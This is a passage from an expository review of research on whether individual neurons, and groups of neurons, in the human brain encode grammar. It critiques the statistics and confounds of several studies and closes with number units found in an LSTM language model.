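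Software then labelled every word with its part of speech, its dependency links and its embedding depth. In "I lost the keys", for example, "keys" is the direct object of "lost" and has a depth of three, while "lost" has a depth of two. The team looked for neurons whose firing before a word depended on the word's labels. According to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech*, the signals emerged up to a second before the word.

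About 9% of the neurons (some 52 cells) responded preferentially to certain parts of speech, such as nouns or verbs. About 16% (93 cells) tracked embedding depth, and another 10% (58 cells) tracked dependency relations, such as whether the upcoming word would be a subject or a direct object. Only about 2% (12 cells) carried information about both syntax and meaning. Infobae's *Cómo el cerebro arma oraciones antes de hablar* (2026) adds that some cells tracked a word's position in the sentence or how close the sentence was to ending.

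To study context, the team used the context-dependent embeddings of large language models and found that the neurons' activity reflected up to five preceding words. As a control, the researchers fed the models randomly swapped sentences or meaningless substitute words, and the models could no longer predict the neurons' firing. The method therefore probably doesn't find a match regardless of the text. The control is weaker evidence about grammar, because swapping a sentence changes its words and meaning along with its structure. And since the average sentence was only about 5.5 words long, the five preceding words are often the whole sentence so far. A neuron affected by whatever came just before could therefore pass this test as well as one that uses the structure of the sentence.

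The team also compared single neurons with local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of thousands of cells around the same electrode, and found that the neurons were more specialised. At a site where the field potential changed with a part of speech, the neuron was often tuned to a different linguistic property. If that holds up, neighbouring cells process different aspects of grammar, and a method that pools their activity will obscure those differences. Sares suggests in *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain* that this may be why researchers have struggled to pinpoint grammar in the brain.

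Accounts of the result differ on how much individual neurons encode by themselves. Infobae quotes the neurosurgeon Ziv Williams, one of the senior authors, as saying that specific neurons react only if a word is a noun. Sares also takes the study to support coding by single neurons, rather than only by patterns across many. Cai told Dolan that the neurons work together to represent grammar, meaning and structure in a "flexible, combinatorial way". Cai's wording fits the figures better. A cell that responds preferentially to nouns does not react only to nouns; it may fire ten times a second before nouns and seven times a second before verbs.

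### Cells for letters and sounds, but none for number

Lakretz and colleagues wrote 152 sentences of two to five words. Many of these form minimal pairs, which differ in one grammatical property. For example, "He smiles" and "They smile" differ in number, while "He smiles" and "He smiled" differ in tense. The 21 patients, who also had epilepsy, read the whole set three times, with a new word on the screen every half second, and listened to it three times. Their only task was to press a button when they read or heard a word related to food.

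The team recorded over 1,000 neurons with Behnke-Fried microwires and fitted an encoding model to each one, like those Leonard and colleagues used for speech sounds. The reading model had 92 properties and the listening model had 94. Grammatical number, for example, was +1 for singular words such as "boy", −1 for plural words such as "boys", and 0 for words such as "why" that are neither. The importance of a property, or of a group of properties, was again how much accuracy the model lost without it.

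Some neurons were very specific. One was in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain near a region that specialises in written words. It responded to the letter *w* in the middle or at the end of a word, as in "flowers", but not at the beginning, as in "will". It did not respond when the patient heard the same words. A neuron in the auditory cortex responded to the *sh* of "she" and to the similar sound written *j*, and another responded to the vowel in "boy".

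The researchers also found cells, which they call amodal, that responded to both written and spoken sentences. These cells were mainly in the middle temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, both classical language areas. Brain scans give good reason to expect such cells there. In *Supramodal Sentence Processing in the Human Brain*, Uddén, Hultén and colleagues (2022) scanned more than 200 people as they read or listened, and found a largely left-sided network that processed both written and spoken sentences.

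In the reading blocks, syntactic properties as a group were relatively important for all the amodal cells examined, but so were other groups of properties. The most specific grammatical effect was in one middle temporal cell, which fired slightly more for two-word questions than for two-word statements, in both reading and listening. No neuron in the whole set was strongly selective for a single higher-level property.

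Lakretz and colleagues had reason to look for neurons tuned to grammar, because earlier work on artificial language models had found that a small fraction of units encode grammatical number. They found none, so they suggest that the brain's code changes between levels of language, from local codes for letters and sounds to a possibly distributed code for syntax.

### What the reviewers objected to

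The editors of eLife, a journal that publishes reviews alongside preprints, judged the evidence for the central claims in *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons* to be incomplete. Three anonymous reviewers praised the recordings but explained why the evidence fell short. One wrote that the paper read like a set of descriptions of a few hand-picked cells. The abstract mentions 1,000 neurons, but the detailed results concern only a handful, so nobody outside the team can tell from them whether a pattern is common or rare.

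The same reviewer doubted that 508 words of text could separate so many properties. For example, many English words that begin with *w* are short and common, such as "what" and "who", so a neuron that responds to longer or rarer words might seem to prefer words with *w* in later positions. The reviewer was also unconvinced that all the microwires lay in the regions the paper names.

Another objection is that the team built minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one grammatical property, but entered them into a general regression with dozens of other properties when they could have compared the two sentences in each pair directly. That would be the most natural test for a number cell, although one pair would not be enough, because "he" and "they" also differ in sound, spelling, and how many people the listener imagines. A number cell would have to respond to "they" as it does to "boys", and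 to "he" as it does to "boy".

The most general problem is multiple testing. With 1,000 neurons and 92 properties there are 92,000 combinations to test. At the usual 5% threshold, if no neuron responded to anything, about

0.05 × 92,000 = 4,600

combinations would still pass. If the tests were independent, the chance that a given neuron would pass at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁹², or about 99%. Nearly every neuron would appear selective for something, and the average neuron for 4.6 properties. Anyone who expected mixed selectivity would find it everywhere in pure noise.

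The calculation shows the size of the risk of false findings, but it doesn't estimate the errors in this paper, which used a more elaborate procedure than 92,000 separate tests. One of the eLife reviewers acknowledged that the procedure may limit false findings within a neuron. It doesn't address the selection of a few examples from many neurons, because the neurons that look most selective by chance are also the most likely to appear in a figure.

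The cell that preferred questions did so in both reading and listening, which is less likely to happen by chance than a preference in only one of them. If each comparison used a 5% threshold and the two had to agree in direction, noise would produce such a cell with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 ÷ 2, or 0.125%, which is about one cell in 800. A search through 1,000 neurons would therefore probably find one by chance, while a search limited to a few amodal cells probably wouldn't. Even if the effect is real, it may not be due to syntax, because questions also differ from statements in their opening words and in what they require of a listener.

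The authors accepted the recommendations and set out new analyses in a provisional response. They will report how many neurons pass in each region after controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The usual procedure sorts the m results from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q,

where q is the tolerated share. The researcher then accepts the first k results. With 92,000 tests and q at 5%, a list of 1,000 accepted results would require p-values of about 0.0005 or less, and about 50 of the 1,000 would be false.

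They will also test the amodal cells by fitting a model to a neuron's activity during listening and using it to predict the same neuron's activity during reading. This is a much better test than checking whether a neuron responds in both conditions, because a cell that fires whenever something demands attention would do that without encoding anything about language. In the original analysis, the importance of properties often differed between reading and listening, so the amodal cells may not pass. A neuron with a genuinely amodal code could also fail because written words arrived at fixed intervals and spoken ones did not.

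The most useful planned control for grammar uses the final *s* sound, which marks a plural noun in "cabinets", agreement with a singular subject in "sits", and nothing in "pass". A neuron tuned to the sound should respond to all three words, whereas a neuron tuned to grammatical number should respond in opposite ways to "cabinets" and "sits" and not respond to the *s* in "pass".

### Is it grammar, or something that comes with it?

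Cai and colleagues' result needs the same scrutiny, starting with how many cells would pass by chance. At an uncorrected threshold of 5%, about 29 of 579 neurons would seem to follow parts of speech even if none did. The team counted about 52. A threshold that loose would make more than half of the 52 suspect, but 52 would still be more than four standard deviations above the expected 29, so some of the cells would be real. With a stricter threshold, nearly all of them would be. (This treats the neurons as independent. Cells from one session share the same words and the same swings in alertness, so false findings can come in clusters, and there were only 14 sessions.)

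A harder question is whether the cells follow grammar or something else that varies with it. Nobody decided what the patients would say, so every grammatical property came bundled with others. The problem is easy to see for embedding depth. English sentences tend to add structure on the right, and conversation is full of short subjects such as "I" and "it". In

[ [I] [want [to [see [him]]]] ]

the depths of the five words are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their correlation with word position (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) is 0.97. A neuron that fired a little more with each successive word, and had no access to phrases, would look very much like a depth neuron.

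Depth and word position are easier to tell apart in sentences with long subjects. In *The keys to the cabinet rattle* the depths are 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 2, and their correlation with position is only 0.38. An analysis can separate the effect of depth from that of position only by using the variation in depth that position does not predict. That share is 1 − r², where r is the correlation, or about 6% in the sentence about seeing him and about 86% in the sentence about the keys. Sentences averaging 5.5 words will often be closer to the sentence about seeing him, and each session supplied only about 750 words on average.

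Other features of speech besides word position also vary with depth. Words late in a sentence tend to be easier to predict than words near its start. Speakers often pause before a sentence or a large phrase, so a cell that is active during pauses would also be active before shallow words. Pitch usually falls over the course of a statement. Sares reports that the grammar cells had little overlap with cells that followed pitch, although Dolan lists pitch among the factors the analysis did not address.

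Parts of speech have the same problem. Nouns and verbs differ in their typical meanings, and both differ from words like "the" and "of" in length and frequency. Subjects in conversation are often pronouns and often refer to people, while direct objects come later and more often refer to things. A neuron that seems to distinguish subjects from objects could be distinguishing people from things. Few cells carried information about both syntax and meaning, which counts against this explanation, but only to the extent that the measure of meaning captured the difference between people and things.

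Dolan reports that the predictive activity in the context analysis peaked about one second before the word. At two or three words a second, the speaker is at that point saying a word two or three places earlier. Grammar makes neighbouring words predictable from each other, so a cell that responds while the speaker says "the" would tend to be active shortly before nouns. Showing that the cell anticipates a noun therefore requires accounting for the word being spoken at that moment.

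One could address much of this by adding position, frequency, pauses, pitch and the neighbouring words to the model, then testing whether depth or grammatical role still improves its predictions. The swapped-sentence control cannot replace this step, because swapping disrupts the link between the neuron's activity and all of these properties at once.

Another approach is to keep the vocabulary constant. In *Decoding words during sentence production*, Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025) had patients say the same six words alone to name pictures and in sentences to describe scenes. They trained classifiers on brain activity for the isolated words, used them to track those words in sentences, and report signals related to syntactic role. Because the words are the same, differences in their frequency or meaning are unlikely to be mistaken for effects of grammar. But the study used larger electrodes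 that pool the activity of many cells, so it can't show whether single neurons are tuned to grammar. Nobody has yet published single-neuron recordings of people saying the same noun as a subject and as an object at matched positions.

Even with perfect controls, researchers must still choose which syntactic measure to use. Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain*, compared three models of how listeners build sentence structure, using brain activity from people who heard Dutch stories. The models build the same structure and differ only in when they add it. In *The keys to the cabinet rattle*, a predictive model opens the sentence and the subject phrase at "The", while a model that adds structure only after the evidence for it has appeared completes three phrases at "cabinet". A neuron that helps build structure at one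 of these points may show no relation to a measure that peaks at the other. Depth is a simple count and does not show when the structure is built, especially in a speaker, who may have planned the phrase before starting it.

Some evidence suggests that Cai and colleagues' cells do reflect language. The strongest responses to linguistic properties came from the left hemisphere, which dominates language in most people. A general signal for effort, or for how far along the speaker is, has no obvious reason to be stronger there. Ojemann (2013), in *Human Temporal Cortical Single Neuron Activity during Language*, reviewed older recordings from awake patients and found that a similar proportion of neurons in each hemisphere changed their activity during language tasks. This seems to conflict with the left-hemisphere result, but those tasks were mostly naming objects and reading words, and the proportion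 of cells that respond is a different measure from how strongly they respond. Cai and colleagues also found language cells in both hemispheres.

The evidence for a left-sided advantage is only moderate because it comes from eight people. Electrodes were in different places in different patients, so apparent differences between regions could partly reflect differences between individuals.

### How much do the two results really disagree?

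| | Cai and colleagues | Lakretz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and neurons | 8 patients, 579 neurons | 21 patients, over 1,000 neurons |
| Activity | Speaking freely | Reading and hearing prepared sentences |
| Material | 10,460 words, about 5.5 per sentence | 508 words, about 3.3 per sentence, repeated |
| Main recording sites | Frontal and temporal cortex | Medial temporal lobe, with fewer neurons elsewhere |
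| What would count as a grammar cell | A cell that responds preferentially to a grammatical property | A cell strongly selective for only one grammatical property |

The difference in criteria probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Cai and colleagues' hypothetical noun cell, which fires ten spikes a second before nouns and seven before verbs, would count toward their 9%. Lakretz and colleagues, who used a stricter standard, would not report it as selective, particularly if it also responded to word length. Conversely, Lakretz and colleagues' amodal cells, whose activity depended on syntax and other properties, might have counted as syntactic cells in Cai and colleagues' conversation study.

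Researchers still disagree about whether single neurons mix several kinds of linguistic information. Cai and colleagues report that cells specialise in syntax or meaning and rarely encode both, while Lakretz and colleagues report that the few higher-level cells they examined each encode several kinds of property. Nastase and colleagues, who expect language to rely on codes distributed over whole populations of neurons, would predict mixing. If the 2% figure means what it seems to, it is a serious problem for their view.

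But the figure has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose 20% of all neurons passed a test for syntax and 10% independently passed a test for meaning. Then we would expect 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%, to pass both. An overlap of 2% shows that the brain keeps syntax and meaning apart only if the shares for each are large enough that we would expect a larger overlap by chance.

Weak tests can also make mixed cells look specialised. If every language neuron carried both syntax and meaning, but noisy data let an experimenter detect each with a probability of only 30%, the experimenter would find both in 9% of the neurons and exactly one in 42%. Of the neurons with at least one detected property, 82% would look specialised, although none is. Comparing the strength of the two responses in each neuron would avoid this error, because it does not treat a weak response as no response.

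The activities also differed. A speaker has to choose a word order and the right verb forms, whereas a patient waiting for a word about food doesn't need to attend to grammatical number in "They smile". Khanna and colleagues found that few neurons selective for speech sounds were selective during both speaking and listening, and the same may be true of grammar. The sentences Lakretz and colleagues used were also so short that they were unlikely to reveal neurons tuned to embedding depth, the most common kind in the conversation study.

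Comprehension alone cannot explain the difference, because Jamali and colleagues found selective neurons in people who were only listening. However, those neurons responded most strongly to particular categories of meaning, and they came from around the left posterior middle frontal gyrus, an area that contains parts of the language network as well as other networks. Lakretz and colleagues had most of their microwires in the medial temporal lobe, where it is easier to find cells that respond to a particular person or character, such as Jennifer Aniston or Shrek, and where few theories of grammar would look first.

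### Why finding no grammar cells does not show a distributed code

Lakretz and colleagues offer the shift from local to distributed coding as a possibility, and note that clinical needs limited their sampling in the higher language areas. The size of that limitation is worth working out. If a share p of the neurons in a region are grammar cells, the experimenter records n neurons there, and the analysis detects a true grammar cell with probability d, then the chance of finding none is

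(1 − p × d)ⁿ.

Suppose 1% of the neurons in a language area encode number and nothing else, which would be a perfectly local code. An experimenter who records 50 neurons there has about a 61% chance of finding none of these cells, even if the analysis detects every one that is recorded. If the analysis detects only 30% of them, the chance of finding none rises to 86%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require recording about 1,000 neurons in that area, as many as Lakretz and colleagues recorded in total.

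Even a detection rate of 30% may be too high. A cell might fire five times a second after plural subjects and four times after singular ones, which over half a second averages 2.5 spikes against 2. With 200 presentations of each kind and ordinary random variation in the spike count, a difference of the expected size would have a p-value of about 0.0009. That would be convincing if the experimenter had tested one neuron for one property. In a search over 92,000 combinations, it would miss the threshold of about 0.0005 from the earlier example, even with a thousand other results passing. The correction the reviewers asked for is needed to trust the cells that pass, but it also makes a failure to find grammar cells weaker evidence that none exist.

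The arrangement of cells could also make grammar cells harder to find. In Lakretz and colleagues' recordings, the firing of fusiform and auditory neurons correlated with the pooled activity on the same microwire, and much less with activity at the nearest large contact. They conclude that many cells near the wire may carry the same information, though one neuron selective for *sh* did not match the activity around it. If neighbouring cells share a property, one well-placed wire has a good chance of detecting it. But if Cai and colleagues are right that grammar cells often differ from the activity around them, finding one takes many recordings from the same small area, and a bundle of microwires picks up only a few cells. An experimenter using microwires would then find letter cells easily and grammar cells rarely, even if the code were equally local for both.

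So the null result should shift opinion only a little. If a local and a distributed code start out equally likely, and the analysis had an 86% chance of missing a local one, the null result raises the probability of a distributed code from 50% to about 54%. With the perfect analysis, it would rise to 62%. Both figures assume that a distributed code would certainly have produced the null result, which slightly favours the distributed code.

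If the code for grammatical number is distributed, it should also be possible to decode number in new sentences from many neurons together, even when each neuron is a poor guide to it. Searching for selective cells cannot test this prediction, and one eLife reviewer pointed out that Lakretz and colleagues did not systematically test it.

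## What do groups of neurons carry that single cells do not?

The combined activity of many neurons can reveal a property that none of them reveals reliably alone. Several teams have looked for language in this combined activity, some with arrays of fine electrodes that pick up spikes and others with larger contacts that average the activity of thousands of cells.

### Adding up weak signals

Suppose a cell fires an average of 2.5 spikes in the half second after a plural subject and 2 after a singular one. Spike counts vary so much from one sentence to the next that the best guess from this cell is right only 57% of the time. But the total count from 100 such cells averages 250 after plural subjects and 200 after singular ones, and it typically differs from its average by only about 15. Guessing "plural" whenever the total is above 225 and "singular" otherwise is right about 95% of the time.

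This assumes that each cell's noise is independent. If one cell separates the two cases by d standard deviations of its noise, and any two cells' noise has a correlation of ρ, then the sum of N cells separates them by

d × √(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

If fluctuations in firing have a correlation of only 0.05 between cells, the accuracy of 100 cells falls from 95% to 75%, and even an unlimited number of cells would reach only 77%. A momentary rise in alertness, for example, makes all the cells fire more, so their summed firing looks like the response to a plural.

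Now suppose half of the cells prefer plural subjects and half prefer singular ones. A decoder can subtract one half's count from the other's, which cancels the shared noise, and with 100 cells it is again right about 96% of the time. This only works if the experimenter recorded the cells at the same time, because cells recorded on different days don't share the same changes in alertness.

A decoder also combines weak signals of a confound just as efficiently as weak signals of grammar. "Keys" has one more sound than "key", so a decoder using a hundred cells that each respond slightly to word length would be good at telling this plural from its singular.

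As in the example with two neurons, a high decoding score alone does not show whether the code is local or distributed. A simple check is to remove the most informative cells and refit the decoder. Accuracy should drop sharply if the code is local and decline slowly if it is distributed.

### Phonemes and words on the same electrodes

One large set of human recordings for this kind of analysis comes from two people who could not speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, analysed activity from eight Utah arrays, four per person, each with 64 electrodes on a patch of cortex 3.2 millimetres square. Six arrays were in or near the motor cortex, and two were in area 44, part of Broca's area in the inferior frontal gyrus. In each of about 20,400 trials,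 a participant read a sentence on a screen, waited for a signal and then tried to say it.

The team fitted encoding models for phonemes, syllables and words to every electrode, then listed the ten electrodes in each array that each model predicted best. On average, 9.3 of the ten appeared on all three lists. Three unrelated lists of ten from 64 electrodes would share only about 0.24 electrodes on average (64 × (10/64)³).

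Gadonneix and colleagues conclude that the same neurons represent several levels of speech at once. The data do show this overlap, but only at the level of electrodes. The recordings are unsorted threshold crossings, so one cell near an electrode could respond to phonemes and another to words. Electrodes also differ in quality. An electrode close to several active cells gives more reliable counts, so it tends to score well for any property that affects those cells.

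The levels are also hard to separate, because the word "keys" always contains the same phonemes. Gadonneix and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that words become decodable well before phonemes do, so the word signal can't be just a sum of phoneme signals. This is a good argument, but the early peak in word decoding coincides with the sentence appearing on the screen and may partly reflect reading.

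Their other main result is that the pattern of activity representing a word changes over time. They trained a decoder on activity at one moment relative to the start of a word and tested it at other moments. A decoder trained one second before the start failed one second after it, even though a decoder trained at the later moment could still identify the word. A given pattern lasted an average of 1.0 second for phonemes, 1.6 for syllables and 2.5 for words.

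A pattern that changes over time can preserve word order even when the traces of neighbouring words overlap. They overlapped here because the participants took about 0.6 seconds per word. If "keys" and "cabinet" each had one fixed pattern, the sum of the two would be the same whichever word came first. If each word instead moves from a "next" pattern to a "now" pattern, then "keys" now plus "cabinet" next differs from "cabinet" now plus "keys" next. Gadonneix and colleagues compare this to the way transformers mark each token's position.

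Grammar needs something similar, since a listener has to keep track of which noun is the subject. Order alone is not enough, because in *The keys to the cabinet rattle* the noun just before the verb is *cabinet*, but the subject is *keys*. Gadonneix and colleagues did not test any syntactic property. Like Jamali and colleagues, they gave each spelling one fixed embedding.

### What Broca's area was doing instead

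Area 44 carried little information about phonemes, syllables or words. In the motor arrays, word decoding was more than 125% higher around the word than five seconds later, compared with 29% and 66% higher in the two area 44 arrays. This is surprising if Broca's area assembles words for speech, but less surprising if it works on the structure of whole sentences.

Two conference abstracts from October 2026 support the second possibility. *Intracortical recordings from inferior frontal gyrus reveal encoding of linguistic and nonlinguistic operations* (Kunz, Madugula and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from arrays in the same gyrus in two people with ALS, which also showed little tuning to phonemes or single words. In one participant, activity changed strongly during sentences. In a controlled follow-up task, syntactic structure, largely independent of meaning, explained most of the difference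 between the activity patterns for different sentences.

Marin Vargas, Yoon and colleagues analyzed neural activity recorded during 131,000 words of sentence repetition (*Representations spanning phonemes to syntax during speech production at single-neuron resolution*, 2026). In the inferior and middle frontal gyri, syntactic properties and context-dependent embeddings from a language model predicted activity much better than the properties of individual words did. Activity recorded by arrays in motor area 6v mainly tracked phonemes and movement.

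This division of labour does not necessarily conflict with the mixture that Gadonneix and colleagues describe. They tested nothing above the level of the word, so their analysis could not have shown whether the frontal arrays differ at higher levels. Marin Vargas and colleagues did find substantial overlap between phonemes and higher-level properties in one array, in the middle frontal gyrus.

If the full papers support the claims in these abstracts, they will be the best evidence so far that groups of neurons in this region carry syntactic information. Neither abstract includes effect sizes or explains how the team separated syntax from word position and pauses. The signal may also not be specific to grammar, because Kunz and colleagues saw similar changes in some tasks without language, such as reversing a melody. They interpret the activity as reflecting abstract operations that are also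 used in grammar.

### Word meanings in the hippocampus

Recordings from the hippocampus provide the most direct comparison between groups of human neurons and language models. In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of neurons while people listened to stories. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, but the more two words differed in meaning, the more the group's activity patterns differed. Yan and Hayden (2026) also report that individual hippocampal neurons respond to many unrelated words.

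*Attention is all you need (in the brain)* adds context. In people listening to podcasts, a neuron's response to a word matched a weighted sum of that word's embedding and the embeddings of words around it:

response ≈ b · (a₀e₀ + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + …).

Here e₀ is the word's own embedding, e₁, e₂ and so on are the embeddings of the context words, the a's are their weights, and b converts the result into a firing rate. The response to "rattle" would thus depend partly on the embedding of "keys". The context words' weights correlated with those that a language model's attention heads assign to the same words.

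These results don't separate syntax from meaning. An attention head may give "keys" a large weight because the word is the subject of "rattle" or because keys are things that rattle. The preprint also reports that neurons respond to a word's position within its clause. This is better evidence of structure, because a listener has to work out where clauses begin, but pauses and common opening words such as "and" often mark those points. A better test would check whether "keys" gets more weight than "cabinet" in the response to "rattle", and whether that reverses in *The cabinet for the keys rattles*.

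Some evidence also suggests that the hippocampal code mostly represents meaning. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* describes a study of bilingual people in which the neurons organised meanings similarly in both languages. A code that depended heavily on one language's grammar would be unlikely to show this similarity.

Even the effect of context is in dispute. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, patients were told two different stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to the person or place, 97% responded the same way in both stories. From the whole group of neurons, the researchers could tell who or what the story was about, but not which story it was. Both findings could be right, because the topic of a story and the few words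 before "rattle" are different kinds of context, and this study looked at responses to people and places rather than to every word.

Decoding language from the hippocampus is also weak evidence of understanding. Live in the Future describes an experiment with 651 neurons from seven patients that resembles the one in Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues (2025), *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*. It reports that the hippocampus kept processing language under general anaesthesia, so neurons can apparently carry information about a sentence that the patient is not following.

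### Activity that grows with unfinished phrases

Larger electrodes cover more of the language network, but each one combines the signals of the cells beneath it. Researchers usually analyse high-gamma power, the strength of very fast voltage fluctuations, which roughly tracks the average firing rate of nearby cells.

In *Neurophysiological dynamics of phrase-structure building during sentence processing*, Nelson, El Karoui and colleagues (2017) recorded from 721 such electrodes in the left hemispheres of 12 patients with epilepsy. The patients read sentences of three to ten words, one word at a time, and then judged whether a short probe such as "he did" matched the sentence. For comparison, they also memorised lists of the same words in random order.

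The team reasoned that a reader has to hold on to every word that is not yet part of a finished phrase. When a phrase is complete, its words merge into one item. The number of items waiting when word n arrives is therefore

open(n) = open(n − 1) − closed(n − 1) + 1,

where closed(n − 1) is the reduction in items caused by merging at the previous word. In the running example, five items are waiting at "cabinet". They merge into one, and "rattle" then makes two.

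| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | rattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items waiting when the word arrives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Items left after merging | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dependency links still incomplete | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

High-gamma power followed this count in much of the temporal and frontal language network, rising with each word and dropping after a phrase closed. Some sites, mainly in the inferior frontal gyrus, also showed a burst at the moment of closing. Activity also dipped after "students" in "ten sad students of Bill Gates", where a reader might briefly think the phrase was over. A finished phrase added about as much activity as a single word, or slightly more (estimated ratio 1.23).

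Nelson and colleagues compared their count with models in which activity depends only on how predictable each word is. The count fitted better in most of the network, and the predictability models fitted better only in a posterior temporal region. But the best of those models based its predictions on only the previous word. A modern language model predicts words far better, so comparing the count with one would be a harder test.

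Meaning is a more serious alternative explanation, because words that form a phrase also form a larger idea. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences did not separate phrase structure from meaning, and suggest repeating the experiment with "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with nonsense. *Dimensionality and ramping* later compared normal with Jabberwocky sentences and found that the difference in activity grew over the course of the sentence in the inferior and middle frontal gyri. At least some of the build-up in these areas therefore probably reflects meaning.

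Even if the signal is syntactic, it may fit dependencies as well as it fits phrases. The title of a published comment on the study, *A dependency look at the reality of constituency* (2017), suggests the dependency reading. The last row of the table counts the links between pairs of words whose second word has not yet appeared. Like the row above, this count rises before "cabinet" and falls there. The correlation between the two rows is 0.90, so an electrode that followed either count would seem to follow both.

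Sound cannot explain every structural effect. *High gamma response tracks different syntactic structures in homophonous phrases* used pairs of phrases that sound exactly the same but are a noun phrase in one sentence and a verb phrase in another. High-gamma activity still differed between them. But the words in each pair differ in meaning as well as in word class, so meaning could still explain the difference.

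### Subjects and objects in prefrontal cortex

The study by Morgan and colleagues reduces the problem of meaning because its classifiers tracked the same six words in different grammatical roles. The words named characters (a chicken, a dog, Dracula, Frankenstein, a ninja and a nurse). The ten patients named pictures of the characters, described scenes in which one character acted on another, and in most cases also listed the two characters without making a sentence.

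In lists and in active sentences such as "Dracula is hitting Frankenstein", the classifiers detected each name around the time the patient said it. In passive sentences such as "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula", they detected both names throughout. The inferior frontal gyrus mostly carried the subject and the middle frontal gyrus mostly carried the object.

This looks like a code for grammatical role, but it appeared only in the passives. Patients produced about three times as many active sentences, so a lack of data does not explain its absence from the actives. Three of the ten patients produced too few passives to include. Morgan and colleagues favour a working-memory explanation, in which a speaker may need to keep both nouns in mind because passives are rarer and longer and reverse the usual order. They also point out that the subject always came first. The two regions might therefore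 distinguish the first noun from the second, whatever their grammatical roles. A language with freer word order would provide a better test.

An earlier preprint from the same group, *A low-activity cortical network selectively encodes syntax*, makes a stronger claim about syntax. It also used surface electrodes and controlled sentence production, with lists as a control, apparently in the same ten patients. It describes three networks, concentrated in the middle and inferior frontal gyri, that process syntax but mostly not words or meaning. Most unusually, the strength of the syntactic information did not depend on how active a site was.

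If this is right, studies that look for grammar only where activity is high will miss part of it. But a sentence differs from a list in more than syntax. It takes longer to plan, contains extra words such as "is" and "by", and requires the speaker to say who did what. Controls for the two characters' identities don't remove these differences. The result is also hard to reconcile with that of Nelson and colleagues, who found that activity increased with structure, although their patients were reading rather than speaking.

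### What an average can hide

A large electrode can miss information that individual cells carry. Suppose half of the cells beneath it fire one extra spike for plural subjects and the other half fire one extra spike for singular subjects. The average is the same for both, so the electrode shows no difference, but a decoder with access to the individual cells could easily tell singular from plural. This cancellation could explain how a site carries syntactic information without becoming more active, if the electrode samples the two groups slightly unevenly.

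It also makes counts of responsive electrodes hard to interpret. In *Intracranial mapping of linguistic structure building during listening speech comprehension*, high-gamma activity followed the rhythm of syllables at 166 contacts, of phrases at only 10, and of sentences at 18. The count for phrases may be low because few cells follow them, or because many do but their responses mostly cancel out.

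When an electrode does show a signal, the average across cells doesn't reveal which code produced it. Suppose 10,000 cells each fire five times a second. With a local code, 100 true plural cells could jump to 30 spikes per second after a plural subject, raising the average to 5.25. With a distributed code, all 10,000 cells could rise slightly to 5.25, giving the same average. Finding the signal at many electrodes doesn't distinguish the two codes either, because selective cells could be scattered throughout the language network. Cai and colleagues found that neurons often differ from the field potential around them, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

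The averaged signal can even follow a property that no single cell represents. Nelson and colleagues suggest that each word or phrase waiting to be merged activates its own sparse set of neurons, and that these sets overlap in one population. If each item activates a random 2% of the cells, five items together activate 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. When the five merge into one phrase, activity falls back to 2%. The averaged signal would therefore rise and fall with the number of waiting items, although each cell responds only to particular items.

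Single-neuron recordings could produce a similar illusion. Any one cell in this population has a 2% chance of being active when one item is waiting and a 9.6% chance when five are. Its average firing rate over many sentences would be higher at deeply embedded words such as "cabinet", so an experimenter could mistake it for a cell that encodes embedding depth.

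## Do single units in language models carry grammar?

Yair Lakretz, whose study found no number cells in people reading and listening, had already found number units in an artificial network. The search is much easier in a network because an experimenter can record every unit, present thousands of carefully matched sentences and switch off units one at a time. Recording every unit removes the main worry with microwires, which is missing the relevant cells. But it is still hard to say what makes a unit a grammar unit.

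### A plural unit and a singular unit

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of network that was common before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and cannot look back, so it has to keep in memory anything it will need later. Each unit has a memory value C, which changes at every word:

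C_t = f_t · C_{t−1} + i_t · C̃_t.

C_{t−1} is the old value and C̃_t is a candidate for the new one. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value is kept, and the input gate i sets how much of the candidate is added. Both lie between 0 and 1. To carry the grammatical number of "keys" to the verb in *The keys to the cabinet rattle*, a unit has to store it at "keys" (i near 1), then keep it (f near 1) and store almost nothing from "cabinet" (i near 0). A forget gate of 0.99 keeps 97% of the value over the three words in between, while a gate of 0.5 keeps 12.5%.

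The network had 1,300 units and was trained only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. The team set each unit to zero in turn and checked how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

Removing unit 776 or unit 988 reduced accuracy far more than removing any other unit. In sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy", accuracy fell from 92.0% to 48.0% without unit 776. In sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy", it fell from 87.2% to 54.2% without unit 988. Removing 776 did little harm when the subject was singular, and removing 988 did little when it was plural, so the team called 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit.

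When the verb directly followed the subject, removing either unit hardly mattered. To find out why, the researchers trained a linear readout of the subject's number on all the other units. The readout worked for a few words but was wrong almost every time at the second noun, because those units had switched to the number of the newest noun. The network therefore has a local code that follows the subject and a more distributed code that follows the most recent noun. An experimenter who used only short sentences could easily have mistaken the distributed code for one that follows the subject.

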